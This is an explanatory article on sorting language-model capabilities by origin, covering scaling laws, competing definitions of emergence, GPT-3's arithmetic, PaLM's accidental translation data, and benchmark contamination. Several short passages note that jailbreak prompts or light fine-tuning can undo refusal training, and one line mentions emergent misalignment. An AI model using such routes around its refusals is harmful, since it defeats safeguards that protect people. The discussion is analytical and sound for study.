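# Classifying AI capabilities by origin: directly trained, generalised from training, and emergent at scale

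## What a capability is and how training produces it

A capability is a kind of task that an AI model can do under stated conditions. Examples include translating French, writing a working program and adding two long numbers. Researchers often sort capabilities by origin. A capability is directly trained if the task, or something close to it, was in the training data or earned rewards during training. It is generalised from training if the model succeeds on cases that its training examples do not cover. It is emergent at scale if the smaller models in a family lack it and the larger ones have it.

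Classifying capabilities by origin takes work because nobody writes them into a model by hand. Programmers choose the data and the learning procedure, then test the model to find out what it can do. In an explainer, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's capabilities as "discovered, not designed". A capability's origin also affects what to expect next. A capability learned from training examples may not extend beyond them, and if one capability appeared unexpectedly at a certain model size, others that nobody has thought to test for may follow.

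### How a language model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter so that the model would have given higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

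The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over many tokens. Suppose a web page contains the line "23 + 34 = 57". A model that spreads its probability over all the two-digit numbers has a high loss on the answer, while a model that can add has almost none. Training doesn't specify addition as a goal, but adding is one way to predict that page well. Memorising the line would give the same loss on that page.

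Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following requests. Developers then change its behaviour through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two common sources of reward: human preferences between outputs, and automatic checks on tasks with verifiable answers, such as maths and code.

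Real pipelines have more steps than this outline. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the one behind Olmo 3, a family of language models. A single base model goes through pretraining, two further stages of similar training and a round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then splits into one version for following instructions and another for reasoning. For the reinforcement learning stage, the developers removed prompts that the model already passed too often, since it had little left to learn from them. An ability of a finished model may therefore trace back to any of half a dozen stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

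### Scale and the scaling law

Scale is the size of a training effort. Researchers measure it in parameters (N), tokens of training data (D) or computing operations (FLOPs, or C). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

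Their main finding concerned the loss. They trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell smoothly as a power law in each of the three quantities, provided that the other two were not the bottleneck. For parameters the law reads

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Every doubling takes off the same 5 per cent, whether it goes from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two. The exponent for compute was smaller still, about 0.05, and at that rate halving the loss would take something like a million times as much compute.

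The formula cannot hold forever, because it heads towards a loss of zero and no model can predict every word that people will write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore gives the law a floor:

L(C) = L_∞ + A · C^−α

Here L_∞ is the loss that remains however large the training effort, A is a constant and α sets how quickly loss falls with scale. On logarithmic axes, the loss above L_∞ falls in a nearly straight line. The slope differs between experimental settings, so the text treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Later research has also replaced the exact trend that Kaplan and colleagues reported, though CSET notes that the general idea still holds.

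The loss curve may not show changes in individual abilities, which matter most for tracing their origin. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic makes up a tiny share of it, so a model could go from failing at addition to doing it competently with almost no change in the average. Progress on single tasks is "more choppy" than the loss, in CSET's words. The central dispute about emergence is whether this choppiness comes from the models or from how researchers score them.

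### Ability, score and tendency

To say when a model became able to add, we first have to define being able to add. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin address this question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, drawing on a long literature on human abilities. They point out that any test needs queries (pairs of numbers, say), a success condition (the output equals the sum) and background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing an output from the model's probabilities. A benchmark fixes one set of queries and one scoring rule, so its score measures how a model performs on those queries under that set-up. The score cannot define the ability, partly because most abilities that people care about have no benchmark, and partly because what counts as doing a task depends on where people will use the model.

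Right answers alone don't show that a model can add. A program that picks tokens at random will very occasionally answer 57 when asked for 23 + 34. Requiring reliability rules out such luck, but a model can be reliably right without adding. A chatbot told to reply "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right every time. Similarly, a model that has memorised the test questions can answer them correctly without doing any addition.

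Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries, in this sense, when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which requires no intention or will. They test for this by checking that the output changes when something relevant to the sum changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but stays the same when something irrelevant does, such as "+" becoming "plus". The chatbot with the standing order to say "57" fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. An evaluator using this method poses many queries under several set-ups, discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task, and looks at how reliably the rest succeed.

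Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has gaps. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish two procedures that always give the same outputs. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test has little to apply to. A harder case is a model trained so well that no prompt gets it to attempt some harmful task. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it can't do the task. One repair is to require that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a fair probability of producing it. Addition avoids most of these problems and is a convenient example because sums are easy to vary and check.

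*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more practically, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. On this view, one wrong answer to a maths problem shows very little, but repeated failure on problems with the same demands suggests a weakness.

A capability also differs from a tendency, or propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, draw the line informally: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The usual model of ability, which comes from the design of psychological tests, makes the chance of success on an item

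P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, too much and too little can both hurt. Take a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, $15 against $10 and $5. A reckless system will miss it and so will a timid one, though both may be perfectly able to do the multiplication. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accordingly multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only within a band.

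Refusals are a common example of a tendency that hides an ability. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model attempts the task, not whether an attempt would succeed. Their evidence is that a little more fine-tuning or a cleverly worded prompt brings the old behaviour back.

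### Why a failed test proves little

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stay fixed in all three cases. Performing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

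Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns the task on the spot from the examples in its prompt or uses them to recognise a task it met in pretraining. Harding and Sharadin suggest that one function of the examples is to specify which task the model should attempt. On their account, chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps, instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Light fine-tuning can also elicit abilities. It technically produces a new model, but if a very small amount is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, though how small the amount must be is a matter of judgement.

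If a model has a capability whenever some set-up brings out reliable success, then one good set-up can establish the capability, but no finite number of failures can rule it out. CSET gives the example of a tester who searches by hand for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, and finds none, although an algorithm might still find one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the test set-up is really a claim about one configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks for AI agents, better elicitation made far more difference than a newer version of the model. Its audit of academic evaluations found that only 21.2 per cent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Such omissions make many published findings that "AI cannot" do something hard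 to interpret.

If a small model fails at addition under every sensible prompt, with and without examples, it is reasonable to conclude that it can't add. Any claim that small models lack an ability rests on this kind of evidence. Successes also need careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. One cause is contamination, which means that the test questions were in the training data.

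### The example of addition

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, without setting out to teach it to add. Brown and colleagues tested eight versions, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on random sums posed in plain English, and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. The smaller versions did poorly, and the second largest did poorly on all but the easiest problems. The largest could add short numbers reliably and longer ones some of the time.

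To check whether the model had simply memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written in two standard ways, and found almost none of them. The model also often failed to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in a calculation than a gap in a memorised table. Neither finding is conclusive. A search for two phrasings would miss the same sum in a price list or a column of accounts, and the failure to carry suggests that the model is doing some calculation but doesn't show what it is.

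Three questions help to classify an ability like this one. Was the task in the training signal, either as text to predict or as behaviour to reward? How far does the model's success extend beyond its training examples? Does performance improve gradually or suddenly with scale? None of these has an obvious answer for GPT-3's addition. The internet is full of sums, but the researchers found few of the test problems in the training data, and only the largest model did well on them.

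## How the three categories are defined and where they overlap

GPT-3's addition is hard to classify partly because "emergent" has no settled meaning, while "directly trained" and "generalised" have fairly settled ones. Researchers have used "emergent" for abilities that nobody trained for, abilities that a model picked up from its training text, and abilities that only large models have. A reader who learns that addition "emerged" in GPT-3 can't tell whether the claim is about the training data or the size of the model.

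Other classifications avoid the problem because they sort abilities by subject matter. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), for instance, divides them into 14 cognitive domains, including perception and two kinds of language competence. Sorting by origin is harder because it requires facts about the training data and about other models, which cannot be learned by testing the finished model.

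### The word before language models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the philosophical term "emergence" to G. H. Lewes in 1875. It generally means that a whole depends on its parts but has features and behaviour of its own. For example, a tornado consists of dust and debris, but people can understand one quite well without knowing any particle physics.

Machine learning researchers usually trace their use of the idea of emergence to the physicist Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct everything else from them. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity some 30 years before they managed to explain it. Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could extrapolate from a few particles, so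 a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Some of these changes are sudden, but they are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so an atomic nucleus, which has finitely many, only approaches such behaviour.

Philosophers also separate weak emergence from strong. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is only unexpected given the rules the parts follow. His example of the weak kind is the glider, a pattern that forms on a grid of cells governed by a few simple rules. The rules don't mention gliders, but anyone who works through them will arrive at one. A language model's output likewise follows from its weights, its prompt and any random draws the software makes, so its abilities are weakly emergent at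 most. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) notes that scientists nearly always mean the weak kind.

Weak emergence depends partly on the observer. In a 1990 note he attached to the essay, Chalmers observes that people call a property emergent when they find it interesting and hard to deduce. Two researchers who know different things about a model could therefore disagree about whether its ability to add numbers was unexpected, without either being wrong about the model.

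### Induced by training, or absent at small scale

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) gave an influential definition of emergence in machine learning in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" for systems like GPT-3. They call a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they apply this definition across the recent history of AI. With machine learning, programmers stopped writing out how to do a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, networks began to learn for themselves which features of an image or sentence matter for prediction. GPT-3 then proved capable of in-context learning, which was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

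By this definition, almost everything a neural network does is emergent. Even when a developer deliberately trains a network to recognise cats, the developer supplies only pictures and labels, and the network learns the rule from them. The definition therefore distinguishes machine learning from hand-written programs, but not directly trained abilities from other kinds. A few pages later, Bommasani and colleagues also use the word more narrowly, describing in-context learning as emerging from scale in GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2.

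The narrower use of "emergence" caught on. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied that "induced rather than constructed" better describes self-organising systems, which tend to produce emergence. He reserved "emergence" for a qualitative change that comes from varying a quantity, as when rising temperature melts ice. His examples included GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared over only a 30-fold increase in model size. He also mentions an experiment in which similar abilities appeared simply from longer training, so the quantity need not be model size.

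In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave this idea its standard definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their paper cites Anderson's article, and *Emergence* (2025) reports that the paper has more than 5,500 citations. Textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still use the definition. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that the model's trainer does not explicitly specify such abilities. He gives this as a reason they are notable, not as part of the definition. It does little to distinguish emergent abilities from others, because a developer who trains a model only to predict the next word hasn't specified any of its abilities, including those that the smallest models have.

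### Six definitions and their conflicts

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four uses of "emergent" in the research literature. They then split one of the four into two readings, which makes six definitions:

- Nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability.
- The model learned the ability from its pretraining data.
- Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
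- Smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the change is sharp and unpredictable.
- The model never saw training data for the ability.
- The model did train on data for the ability, but its developers didn't know.

The last two categories are rival readings of "nobody explicitly trained the model for it". Rogers and Luccioni describe that phrase as the opposite of "learned from pretraining data", but whether the two conflict depends on the reading. They do if the phrase means that the model never saw relevant data, because it then can't have learned the ability from that data. They don't if it means that the developers didn't know what the data contained, because a model can learn something from pretraining that nobody meant to teach it. Rogers and Luccioni add that successful training ought to result in learning from the data. Such abilities could just as well be called "learned".

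They illustrate the unaware-developer reading with chess. ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking but often illegal chess moves, and the web holds a vast number of game transcripts. If that counts as emergence, they remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. The ability would also stop being emergent once a developer found the transcripts, even though the model hadn't changed. This reading measures how well developers know their data, which is useful for anticipating surprises but doesn't help much in explaining where an ability came from.

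One of Rogers and Luccioni's two objections to defining emergence as absence in smaller models is that smaller models can sometimes do the task. They cite studies that got good results from small models by reformatting the inputs and adding helper models, though they concede that this was a lot of help. Meta's LLaMA models also performed very well despite being much smaller than GPT-3. It is therefore safe to call an ability absent in smaller models only when comparing models from one family, trained in similar ways and tested under the same set-up. Even then, one small model's failure may be partly due to chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that larger models acquire an ability more often and earlier across random seeds.

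The other objection is that "emergent", under this definition, can mean no more than "learned". If the small model and the large one both trained on data resembling the test, the large one would do better simply because it has more capacity to learn. This explanation seems right, but the ability still fits the definition because the large model has it and the small one doesn't. An ability can therefore come from the data and appear only at scale, so emergence in Wei's sense is not evidence that the data lacked the task.

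Requiring a sharp change makes the definition harder to satisfy. Rogers and Luccioni find it convincing that some jumps come from the choice of metric. They also argue that researchers have tested too few model sizes to call any jump sharp, and that models between the usual 13, 70 and roughly 150 billion parameters would probably show a smooth curve. Wei accepts that the curve could be smooth, but replies that performance would still be flat up to some size and that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. If he is right, sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, because a smooth rise can also be unpredictable.

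"Emergent" has another meaning in "emergent misalignment", which does not involve scale and refers to a harmful trait spreading from narrow fine-tuning to a model's behaviour in general.

### Can an ability arise without relevant data?

The strongest of the six definitions requires that the model had no exposure to relevant data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has shown that any ability meets it. A researcher would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's answers. This is impossible for a commercial model whose training data is secret. In their view, it was also impossible for models with open data when they wrote, because no method existed for relating a particular output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text.

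Writing new test questions does not guarantee that a model saw nothing like them in training. Researchers can easily check for exact copies, but a new question may closely resemble an old one. Rogers and Luccioni cite an analysis of three popular question-answering benchmarks in which about 30 per cent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training set, and those training sets were tiny compared with a language model's. Some training text may also not be public. OpenAI could have trained on test cases that thousands of researchers submitted to its models before it changed its default policy on such data in 2023. In a well-known study of GPT-4 that Rogers and Luccioni also cite, researchers wrote new test cases, checked them against public web data and concluded that the model had a very advanced theory of mind, meaning a grasp of what other people believe and want. At least two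 later studies came to the opposite conclusion.

How much this argument proves depends on how close the training data must be to a task to count as relevant. If only the test problems themselves count, most of GPT-3's three-digit addition problems were unseen, since OpenAI's search found very few of them in the training data. Addition doesn't qualify if any worked sum counts, because the web contains plenty. Rogers and Luccioni lean towards this broader standard, under which almost no ability of a model trained on the internet could qualify. They still accept that models can do more than repeat what they have read and can generalise within a space that their data cover well, and they give the fluency of language models as an example.

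No available method can show that an ability arose without relevant training data, or trace a given answer to the text behind it. Rogers and Luccioni put the burden of proof on those who claim emergence without such data, which is reasonable for models trained on much of the web. Their argument doesn't rule out generalisation, which is a much weaker claim. A model that adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training data has gone beyond its examples, however many other sums the data contained.

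### Why a jump in accuracy may not be enough

Researchers who study complex systems also object that these definitions ignore what happens inside the network. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve "emergence" for cases in which a system reorganises so that a new and much shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. This reorganisation can be gradual. Fluid dynamics, one of their examples, predicts a fluid's flow from a few bulk quantities, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. A description of this kind is called coarse-grained.

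Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case. New organisation may arise as the system gains components, or the system may go through a phase transition. It may form and use compressed internal representations. It may find a small set of building blocks for encoding regularities. Finally, what it learns on one task may help it solve others.

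Krakauer and colleagues require stronger evidence for emergence in language models than in crystals. In physics, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complicated structure, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. They call a language model a "knowledge-in" system because it acquires facts and rules from an enormous body of human writing while training adjusts every parameter individually. Complicated behaviour is much less surprising when the input was already complicated. They also doubt the popular comparison with phase transitions, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" can mean billions of interdependent parameters, a mass of interdependent text, or both.

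Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. These figures are enough under Wei's definition, but for Krakauer and colleagues they don't settle whether the ability is emergent. They compare such a jump to the sudden improvement in a computer program that does nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, which nobody would call emergent. To meet their standard, a researcher would have to look inside the model and find a compact mechanism for adding that predicts the model's answers without reference to the individual weights.

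The most suggestive example that Krakauer and colleagues give does not involve scaling. Researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

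*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), arranges definitions of emergence from general to specific. It starts with Lewes and Anderson, then moves to John Hopfield, who in 1982 described memory as a collective property of many simple neurons. Next come Wei and colleagues, a loose popular usage that equates emergent abilities with in-context learning, and finally Krakauer and colleagues. The survey adopts this last definition as its standard and turns it into three checks. A researcher looks for a simple circuit that tracks the ability, alters the circuit to see whether the behaviour changes, and tests whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without the remaining weights. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not yet been checked this way.

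Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks there is already a good enough case for calling these abilities emergent. He argues that each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, while an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network, and that the interactions are too complex for anyone to derive the ability from the arithmetic in practice. Rogers and Luccioni had accepted something close to this in 2024, but noted that it holds for most deep learning models, including a small network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Memorised answers are also spread across a network's weights. Havlík may well be right about neural networks in general, but a sense of "emergent" that covers all their abilities can't help sort those abilities by origin.

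Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator has many capabilities, all of them engineered, and no one considers it intelligent. They take intelligence to mean using a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems, often by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists have extended from gravity to electricity and sound. They conclude that language models have shown emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in these models remains unproven.

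Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that most human thinking would fail the same test. In one experiment, people read a story about a general who splits up an army so that it can converge on a fortress from several sides, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding tissue. The same approach solves both problems, but only 3 of 15 people found it when the story was embedded in a memory task and nobody told them it was relevant. Similarly, chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov grants that the inverse square law is a real instance of emergent intelligence, but thinks that expertise usually consists of many narrow skills. If so, breadth of transfer is a poor test of whether a system is intelligent, though still a fair measure of how far an ability generalises.

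### Three separate questions

Most of these disagreements become easier to handle once the three categories are not treated as mutually exclusive. Each describes a different thing: what the training signal contained, how far success extends beyond it, or how the model compares with smaller ones. The comparison with smaller models follows Wei's basic definition and does not establish whether the change is sharp or what happened inside the network.

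If the training signal contained nothing close to the task, reliable success must go beyond the examples, so if the answer to the first question is "no", the answer to the second must be "yes". The comparison with smaller models is independent of both answers. An ability can therefore belong to one, two or all three categories. The table applies the questions to four familiar cases, including translation by PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

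| Ability | Was the task in the training signal? | Does success go beyond the training examples? | Do smaller models lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (GPT-3) | Yes in general: the web is full of sums, though few of the test problems turned up | Probably, for short numbers; less reliably for long ones | Yes: 1, 8 and 80 per cent on three-digit sums as size rises, in the figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite |
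| Translation (PaLM and others) | Yes for PaLM, whose pretraining text included translated sentences | Yes for new sentences; harder to tell for languages with few translated examples | Disputed: *Agentic Large Language Models* lists few-shot translation as emergent, but GPT-3's scores rose steadily with size |
| Chess moves (ChatGPT) | Yes: game transcripts are common on the web | Unclear: many of the moves that Rogers and Luccioni mention were illegal | Unknown: their example concerns a single model |
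| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Not as a deliberate target in early models; yes in current reasoning models | Unclear: worked solutions in the data may resemble the test problems | Yes in early models: Wei reports that it hurt small ones and helped large ones |

Addition arguably fits all three categories, so calling GPT-3's addition "trained" does not rule out calling it "emergent".

Chess transcripts in a model's training data show only that it was trained directly on examples of the game. Games soon reach positions that no transcript contains, so a model that always played legal moves would have learned something about the rules. ChatGPT played a mixture of plausible and illegal moves, which suggests that it had learned some of the patterns but not all of the rules. Finding out whether the skill depends on scale would require testing smaller models of the same family.

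The classification of chain-of-thought reasoning has changed over time. In early models it was a prompting method, and it made small models perform worse. Wei's explanation is that they couldn't produce long chains of reasoning and their attempts led to mistakes. Developers have since trained models to reason this way, for example by using worked reasoning and rewards for Olmo 3. A small model today may reason well because of post-training that the early models didn't have, so its success doesn't show that Wei was wrong about them.

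## Capabilities that were in the training data, on purpose or by accident

Directly trained capabilities range from those rewarded on the exact task to those learned from a few examples that nobody knew were in the data. Olmo 3's developers deliberately trained it to reason step by step. PaLM's ability to translate also counts as directly trained, because its pretraining text happened to include translated sentences.

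### From rewards to stray examples

The clearest case of direct training is rewarding the task itself. If a developer gives a model thousands of addition problems, checks the answers automatically and reinforces the correct ones, the developer has trained it to add. Instruction tuning on addition problems with their answers is nearly as clear a case.

Pretraining text that resembles benchmark questions is harder to classify, because developers may still describe the result as a base model. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives several examples from late 2023 onwards. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction examples into the pretraining text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark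 results to choose between different data mixtures, which steers the data towards the benchmark tasks even if it adds no benchmark questions.

The least deliberate examples are the stray ones in ordinary web text, such as a sum in a price list or a hotel's website in two languages. They can be numerous because pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, contains about 4.6 trillion tokens, of which only 1.6 billion are from post-training. A kind of text that makes up a thousandth of the pretraining data would still contain more tokens than all the post-training data.

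### The source of PaLM's translation ability

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for the origin of PaLM's translation ability in its 780 billion tokens of pretraining data. They used software that labels the language of each token to find passages containing both English and another language. A second program then turned each sentence in those passages into a vector representing its meaning, and paired English sentences with sentences in the other language that had close vectors.

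The search covered 44 languages besides English and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, including at least thousands for each language. About 1.4 per cent of passages were bilingual, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated pair. These figures are lower bounds, since the search excluded translations of single words and translations that didn't involve English. The pairs were also of decent quality. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

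The pairs show that PaLM's training data contained translations, but not that PaLM learned from them. To test that, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of the same data. They first removed the passages with translated pairs, which made up 0.5 per cent of the sample, then the other bilingual passages, then the remaining non-English text. Each time, they replaced what they had removed with more text of the remaining kinds. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

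| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translated pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Also without other non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the pairs lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points, more than half, but lowered the larger model's by only 1.8. With five examples in the prompt, the drops were 5.9 and 3.0 points. The larger model could even translate a little after training on supposedly English-only text, though only from languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest it used foreign text that their software had missed, and similarities between languages that share a script.

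Accidental translation examples explain a large part of the ability to translate in a small model and a smaller part in a bigger one. Nobody has trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on data without them, so their contribution to its translations is unknown. If the trend continues to that size, PaLM relied on them less than the small models did and generalised more from text in single languages.

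The search also led to better prompts. People on the web often label a translation in the language it is written in, so a French version follows "Français:" rather than "French:". When Briakou and colleagues used such labels in their prompts, PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on chrF, which measures character overlap. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often. The labels made no difference once the prompt contained five examples, so the earlier failures were largely due to the prompt.

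### Practising for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models. They evaluated 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then fitted accuracy A to the formula

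A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The "point of emergence", c_e, is the value of log C below which a model does no better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement above it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

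Further experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuned copies of the older models beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models did. The researchers also rewrote ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage, in MMLU's format, in which the model picks from a list of options. The newer models then led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions required the same knowledge as before, so the newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions. This is also evidence against memorised answers being the main reason for their lead on MMLU.

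Training on the task also lowered the scale at which the ability seemed to emerge. The older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10^22 operations, roughly the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After they were trained on 64,000 task examples, they did so at about 6 × 10^20 operations, the scale of a model with 410 million. A straight line in the logarithm of training compute also fitted accuracy better, explaining 95 per cent of the variation, up from 63 per cent. The size at which an ability appears thus depends partly on how much direct training the models have had, and a family of models can seem to gain an ability through scale when the smaller ones mainly lack training on the task.

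The fine-tuning may have taught the older models some of their maths ability as well as revealing what they already had, because it used 200 million tokens of maths data, far more than researchers use in light fine-tuning for elicitation. The newer models' advantage is still real, since a model that has practised maths problems can solve more of them. But the result suggests that this advantage came from the choice of data and not from a better use of compute. The evidence covers models from 2024 or earlier and may not apply to gains from reinforcement learning.

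### Contamination and how to search for it

Contamination is narrower than training on the test task, because it means the test's own questions appear in the training data. If a test includes 482 + 367, thousands of other three-digit sums in the training data count as practice, but a page that gives 849 as the answer to that sum is contamination.

Contamination can make a remembered answer look like a calculation. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with a row of nines. It also gave a row of nines for 12345678 + 8765432, although the correct answer is 21,111,110. The researchers guess that GPT-3 had memorised the first sum because its neater digits make it common on the web, which is plausible. They also guess that it had memorised its answers to small sums and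 could not calculate at all. But a model can remember some sums and calculate others, and the second guess fits poorly with the search by Brown and colleagues, who found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, although GPT-3 got most of them right.

For their other benchmarks, Brown and colleagues searched more generally for overlap, flagging any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the pretraining data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter. They had intended to delete such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in place and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the unflagged items, and found almost no difference in most cases. They acknowledge that the unflagged items might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation.

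Searches like this raise false alarms. This one flagged more than 90 per cent of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, because the passages came from the web. In every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer.

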